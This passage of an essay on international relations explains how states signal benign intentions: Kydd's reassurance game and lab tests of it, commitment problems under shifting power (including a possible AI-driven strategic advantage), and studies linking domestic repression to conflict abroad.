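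Suppose that t is 1/3. If the last round were the only one, two benign states would both defect and get 0.33 each, although each could have had 1. An earlier round might prevent this. Let its payoffs be those in the table multiplied by α, so that α = 0.5 means the first issue matters half as much as the second. Kydd's example is a trade treaty followed by a security treaty.

The early round helps most if benign states cooperate in it and hostile states defect. Each then knows for certain what the other is. To see when this happens, start with a hostile state that considers pretending to be benign. If it cooperates in the first round instead of defecting, it loses α/3 whatever the other state does: it gets 2α/3 instead of α from a cooperator, and 0 instead of α/3 from a defector. In return it may fool a benign counterpart, which happens with probability t. It can then exploit that counterpart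 in the last round and get 1 instead of 1/3, a gain of 2/3. Pretending is not worth it if

α/3 ≥ 2t/3, which means α ≥ 2t.

A benign state has to decide whether to take the risk of cooperating first. With probability t the other state is benign too. Cooperating then gains it α/3 in the first round (α instead of 2α/3) and 2/3 in the last (1 instead of 1/3). With probability 1 − t the other state is hostile, and cooperating loses it α/3. The risk is worth taking if

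t(α/3 + 2/3) ≥ (1 − t)α/3, which means α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t) when t is below 1/2.

If t is 1/2 or more there is no upper limit, because a benign state would be willing to cooperate anyway.

Putting the two conditions together, the first round tells the types apart when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

Theorists call this a separating equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own choice alone, and in a separating one, the types act differently. At t = 1/3, the types separate only if the first issue matters between about 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. Above this range, the first step is too dangerous even for benign states, so both types defect. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the types act alike and an observer learns nothing from their behavior. Below the range, hostile states start to cooperate as well, since a small sacrifice gives them a chance at a larger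 gain.

Even when the signal works, benign states can lose by sending it. At t = 1/3 and α = 1, a benign state that cooperates first will meet a hostile one two times out of three and lose 0.33 each time. It accepts this because it gains a full extra point the other third of the time. A hostile state facing the same odds can gain from cooperating only by cheating later, which is worth 0.22 on average, less than the certain loss of 0.33.

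The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles looks like a first step of roughly this moderate size. Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington, which is a lot to give up if it was only pretending to cooperate. But it kept thousands of long-range nuclear warheads, so it would have survived if Washington had acted in bad faith.

Since 2t/(1 − 2t) is larger than 2t whenever t is between 0 and one half, there is always some first step that works. This is why Kydd wrote that benign states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." If he is right, uncertainty does not force states to assume the worst, even under realist assumptions about anarchy and fear, because a rational state would look for the right first step.

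However, the range narrows quickly as trust falls. At t = 0.2 it runs from 0.4 to 0.67, and at t = 0.1 only from 0.2 to 0.25. Two governments that distrust each other this much would have to find an issue worth between 20 and 25 percent of the main one, but neither can measure the stakes or the other's trust nearly that precisely. Some realists call this a Goldilocks problem and argue that the stakes are rarely, if ever, just right.

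The result also depends on the simplifying assumptions that each state is either benign or hostile on every issue and that neither grows stronger between the rounds. The algebra above also leaves out a second equilibrium. If each state expects the other to defect in both rounds, defecting is the best reply, whatever t and α are. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside because states that trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle on it when a better one is available. That is a reasonable judgment about how sensible states behave, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

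### The game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model by paying people to play it. They ran 18 sessions at a Purdue University laboratory with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. The payoffs were those in the table, in dollars. In each game, a computer paired two players at random, gave each a type, and told them the chance that the other was benign (one third, one half or two thirds) and the stakes of the first round (α of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2). After the first round, players guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how confident they were.

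They chose these settings to favor cooperation. According to the model, benign players should have cooperated in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and two benign players should always have ended up cooperating under 14 of them.

As Kydd's theory implies, cooperating first was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players became less willing to cooperate first as the stakes (α) rose, but hostile players stopped at lower stakes, with a sharp fall between α = 0.2 and α = 0.4. Benign players sent less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at α = 0.2 but nearly 85 percent at α = 2. If about half of all players were benign, the likelihood ratio was less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and a little under 6 at the highest. Players noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after a cooperative act when the stakes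 were higher. Two benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had middling stakes.

But the signals worked much less well than the model predicted. When trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the last round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at middling stakes. The model predicted that they would never fail at one third trust when α was 0.8 or 1. Across all levels of trust, the highest success rate for benign pairs was just over 40 percent, at α = 0.6. When trust was high, their success rate peaked at 54 percent, at α = 1.

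Some benign players may have defected because they correctly expected others to defect, so Yoder and Haynes used the participants' actual behavior to work out when a benign player should have cooperated first. Benign players still defected in 43.4 percent of those cases. With high trust and α = 0.6, cooperating first earned 91 cents on average, while defecting earned 65.

The defectors also learned less from what they saw. When the other player cooperated, defectors raised their trust by 0.19 on average and cooperators by 0.25. Defectors guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time and cooperators 79 percent. Dislike of risk could explain why someone refuses a good bet, but not why that person is worse at reading the evidence. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait that only some people have. They think offensive realism, the theory Mearsheimer defends,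 fails as an account of what rational states must do but may describe how some leaders behave.

Students playing for a dollar face a very different decision from a cabinet considering whether to disarm. Professional diplomats may reason better than the students, in which case the model would fit them better. But Quek cites a study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the general public did, which is some reason to doubt that the difference is large. The players also had advantages that governments lack. They knew the exact odds of facing a hostile partner, saw every move clearly, and could not lose anything they had brought with them. Governments do have years to repeat their signals, however, and they can talk to each other, which the players could not do.

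### Why reassuring is harder than threatening

Most scholars accept that a state can convince a rival it is willing to fight, but many doubt that it can convince a rival it is harmless. Yoder attributes the difference partly to how costly each signal is for an honest state.

A leader who means to fight can make an honest threat at no cost, because a leader who ties their hands is penalized only for backing down. Even when such a leader spends money on the signal, the spending usually buys something useful. Extra divisions on the border help convince the rival and also help defeat it if it attacks. Quek calls this a reducible cost, and it is far more common in threats than money spent only to send a signal.

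Honest reassurance usually leaves the sender more exposed. A state with no wish to expand can still make itself less safe by passing up an easy conquest or by making the deep arms cuts that realists warn about. India could not halve its army to reassure Pakistan without weakening itself against China. Arms control has the same problem. An agreement that treats both sides equally may also suit a hostile state, so a convincing one has to favor the other side. The inspections that enforce an agreement can also reveal where the sender is weak.

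If defensive weapons are cheaper than offensive ones and observers can tell the two apart, a benign state can buy them without giving anything up. But many hostile states would also buy them under those conditions, so the choice is only weak evidence of benign intentions. If offensive weapons are cheaper, buying only defensive ones is much stronger evidence, but the benign state has to pay more for its safety.

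These costs make benign states reluctant to send strong signals, so they send weak ones that a hostile state can copy with little sacrifice. Yoder adds that a rising state has further reasons to behave well until it is strong, but exposure would discourage strong signals even if the balance of power never changed.

Voters rarely seem to mind when a leader turns out tougher on a rival than promised, so publicly promising restraint may do little to tie a leader's hands. Yoder reports that in experiments the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or did not punish them at all. Two studies, one of them by Quek, had found that audience costs could make assurances credible, but later researchers could not reproduce either result. Both studies also dealt with crises in which an assurance comes attached to a threat, as in "stop or I'll shoot," which implies that whoever stops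 is safe. They did not test whether a government can bind itself to decades of restraint, and no leader can make promises on behalf of successors.

Allies could punish a broken promise instead, by leaving or by building their own nuclear weapons because they no longer trust their protector. But they will do this only if they dislike the new policy and can manage without the ally that broke its promise. If they fear the same rival, they may welcome the change. Kydd once suggested that a leader could publicly embrace a pacifist ideology, so that voters would object to any aggression. This would bind the leader more firmly, but it would also limit what the country could do against every other enemy.

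A government may do better to signal its intentions through domestic policy. In a recent article on the domestic sources of international trust, Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies can reveal a state's international intentions without opening it to exploitation, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. For example, when Gorbachev let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile in 1986, the Soviet Union became no easier to attack. In Kydd's game, a benign state hesitates to go first because it may lose α/3 to a hostile partner, and a domestic reform largely removes that loss. But the reform is evidence about foreign policy only if an aggressive government would find it harder to make than a peaceful one would. That depends on how governments' behavior at home is related to their behavior abroad.

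The cost of honest reassurance also affects what an observer should conclude when none arrives. Kydd wrote in 2005 that because suitable signals are always available, the natural explanation for a failure of reassurance is that at least one of the states was hostile. The Purdue results suggest caution about that inference. Even in their most favorable case, with a two-thirds chance that each player was benign and α = 1, 46 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate. At those odds, about 44 of every 100 pairs would be benign on both sides, and about 20 of those would fail. At most 56 pairs with a hostile member would also fail, so at least a quarter of all failures would be between two players who would both have preferred to cooperate.

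Seeing a costly signal should usually change an observer's beliefs more than not seeing one. Suppose that 30 percent of benign states would make a deep, one-sided cut in their forces, because the rest find it too dangerous, and that 5 percent of hostile states would. An observer who starts out thinking a state is equally likely to be benign or hostile should raise the probability that it is benign to about 86 percent after seeing the cut, but lower it only to about 42 percent if the cut never comes.

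## Why behavior before a shift in power may not predict behavior after it

In Kydd's reassurance game, both states are as strong in the last round as in the first. But governments worry most about rivals that will be much stronger later, and a rival's growth makes its friendly behavior harder to interpret. Yoder argues that a weak rising state will often cooperate with stronger ones whatever its goals.

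### Why weak rising states cooperate

Sometimes a state holds back simply because it is weak. Like the opportunistic states that Yarhi-Milo describes, it may want to seize an island but leave it alone while stronger states stand ready to stop it. This need not involve deception. Its leaders may never have discussed seizing the island, because they had no decision to make.

A rising state with hostile goals also has reason to hide them at first, because revealing them early may provoke opposition that stops its growth. If it waits, it can press its demands later on better terms.

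Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. China had not yet made any significant attempt to change the international order, and it cooperated with US-led institutions. A China content with that order would have acted this way, but so would a China that planned to overturn it in thirty years, because cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep its economy growing fast. The likelihood ratio of China's good conduct was therefore close to 1. American observers knew this, so China could hardly reassure them even if its goals were benign. Washington responded by hedging, meaning it competed with China to protect itself in case relations turned bad, but stopped well short of war.

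The same reasoning makes a declining state's intentions easier to infer than a rising state's. Observers have already seen how the declining state behaved at the peak of its power, when others could do least to restrain it. By that standard, China in 2005 had better evidence about American goals than the United States had about Chinese goals.

Not every hostile state waits, however. Yoder notes that in models of reassurance the greediest states reveal their aims at once, because they would rather take what they want now than avoid opposition. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that standard models predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow, yet Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Two decades of good behavior is therefore some evidence that a state is unlike Germany and Japan then, but little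 evidence of whether it is content or hostile and patient.

### The reassurance game with a large later prize

Kydd's game can show how strong the temptation to wait is. Suppose a rival expects to gain an advantage that will make the later stakes fifty times the present ones. The first round then has a weight (α) of 1/50, or 0.02. Hostile states stop pretending when α ≥ 2t, where t is the level of trust, so in this case trust would have to be 0.01 or less.

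A hostile rival therefore has reason to imitate a benign one unless the observer is 99 percent sure that it is hostile. If the observer sees a one-third chance that the rival is benign, a hostile rival gives up less than 0.01 by cooperating in the first round and can expect to gain about 0.22 in the last. When the observer puts that chance at one half or more, all hostile states cooperate at first, and benign states then trust them and lose. When it is lower, Yoder and Haynes explain, hostile states pretend only some of the time, so a friendly act is still weak evidence that a state is benign.

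Benign states also stop cooperating when trust (t) falls below about 0.98 percent. The types therefore act differently only when trust is between 0.98 and 1 percent, and no government could hit a range that narrow.

One remedy is to ask the rival for a larger sacrifice now. At a trust of one third, the sacrifice must be at least two thirds of the later stakes. A state that expects to grow by a few percent relative to its rivals may be able to give up that much, but a weak state that expects to dominate them seldom has anything worth two thirds of its future dominance.

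### How far ahead leaders look

The factor of fifty has to reflect how much the later prize is worth to the leaders deciding today. If they care only a tenth as much about something twenty years away as about the same thing now, a prize fifty times as large is worth only five times as much to them. Then α is 0.2, and pretending stops being worthwhile when trust falls to 10 percent, rather than 1 percent. An aging leader who wants a conquest in their own lifetime has less reason to wait than a party that expects to rule for another century.

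Years of cooperation may also reveal little about a rising state's intentions because the established power is not trying very hard to learn them. The political scientist David Edelstein argues in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that leaders of established powers tend to put off dealing with distant and uncertain threats, because cooperating with a rising state brings profits now. The rising state usually gains from the delay, so the two can get along for many years without either trusting the other.

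### The commitment problem

Even if the observer learned exactly what the rising state wants and plans, there could still be a war. The political scientist Robert Powell calls the reason a commitment problem, meaning that states may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement they will later want to break.

Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* models two sides that divide a stream of benefits year after year. Each can fight at any time, fighting destroys part of the benefits, and the winner keeps the rest. They can agree how to divide this year's benefits but cannot make binding promises about later years.

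Suppose the benefits are 1 unit a year and each year counts for 90 percent of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war destroys a fifth of that, leaving 8 for the winner. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to the declining state and 2.4 to the rising one.

Both states would do better with a permanent split of 60 to 40 in the declining state's favor, worth 6 and 4, than with war. But the declining state knows that the rising state could get 5.6 by fighting next year, and so would no longer accept 4. If the declining state waits, it can count on at most all of this year's benefits, worth 1, plus what it could get by fighting next year, worth 2.4, or 2.16 after discounting. That total of 3.16 is much less than the 5.6 it can get by fighting now, so it attacks.

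If its chance of winning fell only from 70 to 65 percent, waiting would be worth up to 5.68, and the two could strike a bargain. War comes from a shift in power that is large and fast compared with what the rising state can hand over in the meantime. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the conflict research blog *Political Violence at a Glance*, explains that both sides would like the rising state to guarantee its restraint, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant.

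Learning about a rival can even make war more likely, if it shows that no acceptable deal exists. In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastward but refused to assume so. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) recounts that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

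This argument may not apply to every rising state. Powell concedes that the model requires a very large shift in power, which may look implausible because a declining state can offset some of its loss by spending more on arms. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that, in a model with full information, shifts in power never cause war if states can bargain over the sources of their power. States sometimes create demilitarized zones or give up arms programs to avoid such wars. It is harder to see how a country would bargain away economic growth, or how others would check that it had.

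In Powell's model, the rising state also takes whatever its strength allows. A state content with its share would not be tempted to take more as it grew stronger. The declining state would then need to know only that its rival was content and would stay that way, which would again require inferring the rival's goals.

### When the advantage might be permanent

A decisive strategic advantage would be the largest possible shift in power, since its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how a country that might gain one through AI could convince others that it would not "trample" them, meaning use the advantage to threaten their survival. They discuss how the United States could convince its adversaries, but the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. They stress that nobody knows whether such an advantage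 is possible, and that fear of it could lead to preventive war anyway.

The power shift problem is that a state's behavior under today's constraints may not show how it would act once free of them. Penalties that look severe today may also be trivial by then, especially if AI has made the country enormously rich. The type shift problem is the realists' point that a state's aims can change. Superintelligent AI makes this problem worse because the same leaders may want more once dominance is within reach. No government leader has ever held that much power, so leaders' past conduct is a poor guide to what they would do with it.

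In their model, one state chooses a signal, and the other then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the first state gets the advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it benefits an aggressive state but not a restrained one.

In this model, a state cannot prove that it is restrained by burning money. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 10, and dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive state. A restrained state will pay at most 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state will pay up to 110, because it avoids the war and also gets to dominate. The aggressive state will therefore match any amount the restrained state is willing to pay. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state owes them whether or not it later dominates.

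A state that means its threats will usually accept greater losses to be believed than a bluffer will. The incentive is reversed when a state on its way to dominance tries to look harmless, because a dishonest state then has more to gain from being believed than an honest one.

The proof assumes that the signal lowers both types' payoffs equally. A signal that lowers the aggressive state's payoff much more than the restrained state's could still distinguish them in principle, but with these numbers it would have to lower the aggressive state's payoff by at least 110 and the restrained state's by no more than 10. Tying hands instead relies on a penalty for breaking a promise. If the penalty is larger than the gains from dominance, both types will hold back, and the observer doesn't need to know which it faces. But a state with a decisive advantage might escape the penalty, because nobody would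 still be able to impose it.

Patell and Guest work out how much type shift an observer can tolerate. If the observer would lose c by going to war and V by being trampled, it should refrain from war only if the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive is no more than c/V. With c at 10 and V at 100, the limit is 10 percent. If the chance of such a turn were 2 percent a year, it would reach about 18 percent after ten years. But the limit rises with c. For a preventive war between countries with large nuclear arsenals, c might be 80, and then even a 50 percent chance of a turn to aggression would not justify starting one.

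Real observers would also be unsure about many of the model's assumptions. An adversary might think it 50 percent likely that a decisive advantage is possible, 50 percent likely that its rival would get it first, and 50 percent likely that the rival would then use it to trample others. Multiplied together, these give an overall risk of 12.5 percent. If the adversary will accept only a risk below 10 percent, reassurance only has to lower the last estimate from 50 percent to below 40 percent. A signal might do that even if it is far too weak to settle what the rival intends.

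### Whether unfriendly behavior is better evidence

Almost every weak rising state has reasons to be friendly, so unfriendly behavior from one seems to be evidence about its intentions. The state has risked opposition when it was least able to withstand it.

Suppose that 95 percent of benign rising states and 80 percent of hostile ones behave well toward the leading power over some period. An observer who starts at even odds and sees good behavior should raise the probability that the rival is benign to only 54 percent. After bad behavior, the probability that it is hostile should rise to 80 percent.

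Bad behavior is also less likely to fade as power shifts. Yoder points out that a state willing to fight over an issue while weak will be more willing when strong, whereas a state that cares only moderately has good reason to back down while weak. So if a weak China risks a clash over a reef, observers can be fairly confident that a strong China will care about the reef too.

Issue ambiguity is uncertainty about which of a state's aims explains an act. Yoder lists four aims that could explain China's push for control in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. The United States has little interest in the islets themselves but a strong interest in the military balance and the sea lanes. China's conduct there reveals little about how it would treat the United States elsewhere if its motive is identity, but a great deal if its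 motive is control of shipping. In either case, China would have reason to say that its motive was identity.

Britain faced the same puzzle with the United States in the late nineteenth century. Yoder notes that the Western Hemisphere disputes on which Britain gave way mattered far more to Washington than to London. The wider questions that remained mattered to both countries, and their goals on those were largely compatible. A British observer who extrapolated from American conduct in the 1890s would have wrongly expected the rivalry to worsen as the United States grew stronger.

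China could follow the same course once it has settled the disputes near its coast, if its goals for the world economy are compatible with American ones. It could also do the opposite, because a weak state has to spend its limited resources on what matters most to it and may leave alone an issue its rival cares about until it has more resources.

A state may also exaggerate its hostility. When two governments already know that they disagree, each gains by seeming ready to fight, because the other may then concede more. Yoder partly explains China's change of slogan from hiding its capabilities and biding its time to "striving for achievement" this way. Once it was clear that American and Chinese goals conflicted, China had less reason to play down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea and more reason to show how much it cared about them. So its tougher conduct does not prove that its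 earlier mildness was insincere.

All this makes unfriendly behavior weaker evidence of hostility. If 15 percent of benign rising states, rather than 5 percent, would quarrel with the leading power over local matters, a quarrel should raise the probability of hostility only from 50 to 57 percent.

### Removing the reward for pretending

An observer can try to change the rival's incentives so that its behavior becomes more informative. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) proposes limited containment that stops short of war. The declining state might keep some export controls and strengthen its alliances even while the rival behaves well. A hostile state pretends to be friendly only because it expects a reward, and containment makes the reward smaller. Fewer hostile states will then pretend, so friendly behavior becomes better evidence that a state is benign.

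The reassurance game gives a rough idea of how much containment this takes. At a trust of one third, if the later stakes are twice the present ones, the observer has to cut a hostile state's potential gain from later cheating by only a quarter. If the later stakes are fifty times the present ones, it has to cut that gain by 97 percent, which is hardly limited containment. If the rival is benign, hedging also gives it a real grievance.

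A declining state can also withdraw from a region and watch what a rising state does there. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, argues that withdrawal removes constraints on the rising state, so a hostile one is more likely to try to remake the region's order. If the rising state leaves that order alone, its restraint is stronger evidence that it isn't hostile than it was before the withdrawal.

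The historical evidence for both ideas comes largely from Yoder's dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline* (2013), which examines four cases. Britain withdrew from the Western Hemisphere around 1900, and friendship with the United States followed. The United States withdrew from Eastern Europe, where Soviet conduct helped bring on the Cold War. In the other two cases, Britain opposed a rising Germany in the 1890s, and the United States did not oppose the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Yoder finds that the cases largely support the theory but that leaders were mostly unaware they were gaining information this way. Four cases can illustrate the mechanism but are too few to show how often it works.

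Withdrawing from a region to learn a rival's intentions can do serious harm, and the people who live there may suffer most of it, as Eastern Europeans did. Graefrath's *The false peril of great power retrenchment* (2024) disputes the common view that rivals regularly exploit such withdrawals and greatly harm the power that leaves. Even if the harm to that power is modest, a rival's motives for exploiting a withdrawal can be as unclear as its motives for any other unfriendly act. Soviet leaders, for example, said that their conduct in Eastern Europe came from insecurity and the needs of the moment.

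It is easy to overstate how much shifting power undermines reassurance. Yoder notes that in formal models, friendly signals usually stay informative enough to avert all-out preventive war between states with compatible goals, although large shifts still lead to damaging conflict short of war. Schram and Yoder argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that states' ability to do moderate harm to each other can itself make their assurances more credible.

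These methods are weakest when a decisive strategic advantage is at stake. A patient hostile state that expected to dominate the world in ten years would not reveal its hostility for the sake of one region, even a tempting one. An observer would learn more from how the rival behaves where it already has overwhelming power and no reason to wait. For most governments, the only such place is their own territory.

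## Whether states that repress at home are more aggressive abroad

If a government's conduct at home shows how it would treat foreigners who were equally unable to resist, then governments that torture, kill and imprison their critics should also threaten and attack other countries more often than other governments do. Most political scientists who have looked for this pattern, using data that begin in the 1970s, have found it. But the pattern is modest, and different explanations for it lead to different forecasts about a state that is about to become much stronger.

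### Why violence at home might spread abroad

Rulers may handle disputes abroad the way they handle them at home, an idea scholars call the normative transfer thesis. Sobek, Abouharb and Ingram (2006), in *The Human Rights Peace*, treat respect for human rights as a restraint that a government imposes on itself. A government that respects rights has decided to settle political disputes without violence, and they expect it to deal with other governments in the same way. By the same reasoning, a government that shoots strikers may come to see force as the normal response to a quarrel with a neighbor. If the thesis is right, repression is evidence of a habit that should survive a change in the balance of power.

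Repression also removes people who might stop a war. A leader who can jail the opposition and close newspapers doesn't have to persuade anyone that an invasion is worth launching. The lawyer William Burke-White argues in *Human Rights and National Security* (2004) that constitutional protection of basic rights does more to keep a state peaceful than elections themselves. He adds that a government can restrain its successors by building these protections into its institutions. If he is right, such protections would ease the type shift problem, because courts and newspapers can outlast the leader who tolerated them.

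However, the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel notes in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) that authoritarian leaders can more easily choose either escalation or cooperation. A dictator can start a war or give up disputed territory without asking a parliament. Fravel cites research by Paul Huth and Todd Allee, who found that democratic leaders were less likely to threaten force over territory and more likely to negotiate. But once talks began, democracies that wanted to change a border were no more willing to make concessions than dictatorships that wanted to do so. A lack of domestic checks may therefore make a state's conduct harder to predict as well as more violent.

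Another kind of explanation attributes the danger to the ideological distance between two states. Gries (2022), in *Beyond Power Politics*, proposes that ideology affects foreign policy by changing how threatening and powerful another country seems. A democracy and a dictatorship might then distrust each other while two dictatorships get along. In that case, the dictatorship's repression would help predict its relations with democracies, but it would not show that the dictatorship starts the disputes.

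Domestic conduct could also reveal a state's type directly. Andrew Kydd's *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) argues that states that only want security can show it in ways that include their ideology, their treatment of minorities and weak neighbors, and their military policy. An ideology that claims the right to rule other peoples is plainly a bad sign. A government that only wants to be safe gains nothing by persecuting a small, harmless minority, so such persecution suggests that a government wants something besides safety.

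Persecution of a minority is much weaker evidence that a state will be aggressive abroad if the government has reason to fear the minority. Suppose the minority lives along a border, has relatives on the other side, and includes people who want to secede. A frightened government with no aggressive intentions abroad might persecute it too, so the likelihood ratio of the persecution moves toward 1.

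Finally, a government may repress because it is getting ready for war. In *Repression and International Conflict*, a master's report at the University of Texas, Hummel (2014) argues that mass repression is a costly signal of readiness to use force, since it takes money, damages a government's legitimacy and may provoke more unrest. Repression also builds up the security forces and silences people who would oppose a war. Hummel's example is the United States, which prosecuted members of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, before and during the First World War. On this account, a sudden increase in repression is a warning about the next year or two, but implies little about what a state would do in twenty years.

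### When danger causes repression

Foreign conflict can also cause repression at home. *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* (Artabe, Chapa and colleagues, 2023) points out that citizens who fear an attack tend to rally behind their leaders and care less about the rights of minorities. Leaders can then jail opponents in the name of security. Preparing for war may also take money from popular social programs and so lead to protests, which leaders put down. Democracies also repress people when they face foreign threats. The American government began planning camps for Japanese Americans as early as 1936, and Ukraine charged the pro-Russian politician Viktor Medvedchuk with treason in 2021.

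To test the idea, Artabe and colleagues combined six indicators into a single score for the external threat a country faces: whether it has a rival, whether another state disputes its territory, whether it lies between two rivals, how many borders it has, its neighbors' military spending, and how long ago another state last targeted it. They compared this score with repression from 1980 to 2016 in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The comparison was within each country over time, so lasting differences of culture or history between countries could not produce the result. They also controlled for democracy, income, population and civil war.

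A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in external threat was associated with a rise of 14 percent of a standard deviation in repression, a real but small effect. Threat also led governments to get better at collecting taxes, and governments with more revenue can pay, train and supervise their police better, which reduces abuse. But this offset only about 6 percent of the direct harm.

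This result makes repression weaker evidence of hostility. Suppose that 60 percent of hostile states repress harshly, compared with 20 percent of benign states that feel safe. Harsh repression then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of hostility. If the benign states feel threatened and 40 percent of them repress harshly, the ratio falls to 1.5. An observer should therefore consider how threatened a repressive government feels, and the observer's own forces may be part of the threat.

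Civil war can also make repression appear to cause conflict abroad. According to *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, states in civil war are substantially more likely to get into military disputes with other states. These disputes usually grow out of the civil war itself, for instance when a neighbor intervenes or the fighting crosses a border. Governments fighting rebels also torture and kill more people. A comparison that ignores civil war would therefore find that repressive states get into more disputes, even if repression had no effect on foreign policy.

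### When insecure rulers buy quiet borders

Fravel argues that a government that is insecure at home will often make concessions to its neighbors because it needs their help. He calls the result a "diversionary peace," in contrast to the theory of diversionary war.

The evidence is China's handling of the 23 territorial disputes it had between 1949 and 2005. Fravel sorts them by the kind of land at stake:

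| Kind of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | Settled by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (land borders) | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Homeland (Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 17 |

China received less than half of the disputed land in most of the settlements where it compromised. It received 18 percent in its dispute with Burma, 29 percent with Mongolia and about 22 percent with Kazakhstan. It got none of the Wakhan corridor in its dispute with Afghanistan, and 4 percent of the land it disputed with Tajikistan in the Pamir mountains. China did not compromise in the two homeland settlements, in which Britain and Portugal agreed to hand back Hong Kong and Macao.

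China's offers to compromise over territory came in clusters, mostly when the Communist Party was least secure. Fravel traces them to the revolt in Tibet, the failure of the Great Leap Forward (the economic campaign that ended in mass famine around 1960), the upheaval after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and separatist violence in Xinjiang. Ethnic minorities live in most of China's land border regions, and the state was weak there. A rebellion in such a region is much harder to crush if the rebels can get weapons and shelter from a neighboring country. China therefore gave up land, and in return its neighbors could close the border to rebels, hand over their leaders, or affirm that the region belonged to China.

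So repression and peaceful conduct abroad had the same cause. Fravel writes, "While such behavior is peaceful, its source is not necessarily benign." China gave its neighbors good terms, while Tibetans and Uyghurs lost possible refuges and sources of support.

This is strong evidence that a repressive government is not bound to be aggressive on every issue, but weaker evidence about how such a government acts once it feels secure. A regime that gives up land because it needs help may stop when it no longer needs help. However, Fravel notes that China compromised in eight disputes during the 1990s, while its power was growing rapidly. But the Party was also nervous in those years, so the effects of growing power and insecurity are hard to separate.

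The article explains China's compromises but not its uses of force. In the same period China fought India in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1969, and invaded Vietnam in 1979. Since 2005 it has built military bases on reefs in the Spratly Islands, and in 2020 its soldiers fought Indian troops along a frontier that it had once offered to divide. The homeland row of the table may be the most useful result for forecasting. China never offered a compromise where it saw the land as part of the Chinese nation and the Party's legitimacy depended on recovering it. The stakes in a dispute predicted China's conduct better than how harshly it was ruling at the time.

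### What the statistical studies found

Most studies of whether repressive states are more aggressive abroad count militarized interstate disputes, a standard catalog of occasions on which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. The catalog includes both the world wars and seizures of foreign fishing vessels by patrol boats.

Caprioli and Trumbore (2003), in *Ethnic Discrimination and Interstate Violence*, matched the catalog with data on how states treat ethnic minorities. Among states already in a dispute, those that discriminated more showed more hostility and were more likely to use force first, after controls for other causes of force. Their companion article, *Identifying 'Rogue' States and Testing their Interstate Conflict Behavior* (2003), uses a broader index that combines gender inequality, ethnic discrimination and state repression to predict which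 side uses force first.

These tests compare states after a dispute has started, so they can't show whether repressive states get into more disputes. *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (Caprioli and Trumbore, 2006) found that the states with the worst human rights records were more likely than others to get into disputes, including violent ones. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *The Constructivist Peace* (2012), points out that the result holds after controlling for the type of government. It therefore doesn't just reflect dictatorships and democracies fighting each other. But a state can also get into a dispute because another state threatens it.

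Sobek and his coauthors studied all pairs of states from 1980 to 2001 and found that two states that both respected human rights were less likely to come into conflict, again after controlling for democracy. *Shared Human Rights Norms and Military Conflict* (Peterson and Graham 2011) covered almost the same years but also looked at pairs in which neither state respected rights. It found that pairs in which both states respected rights were the most peaceful, followed by those in which neither did, and that those in which only one did were the most prone to conflict.

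This middle result fits poorly with the simplest version of normative transfer. If violent rulers just took their habits abroad, two of them together should make the most dangerous pair. Peterson and Graham suggest that similar governments may have fewer conflicts of interest, which fits ideological distance better. They still found that pairs of restrained states were more peaceful than pairs of abusive ones, so habit may explain part of the pattern.

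The largest effect comes from research on territory. Mitchell and Trumbore (2014), in *Rogue states and territorial disputes*, found that a bad human rights record raised the chance that a state would claim another state's land by as much as 500 percent. New territorial claims are rare, though. If the chance for a pair of states were 1 in 1,000 a year, a 500 percent increase would make it 6 in 1,000. A claim is also not an attack, and China claimed land from most of its neighbors before it settled with them.

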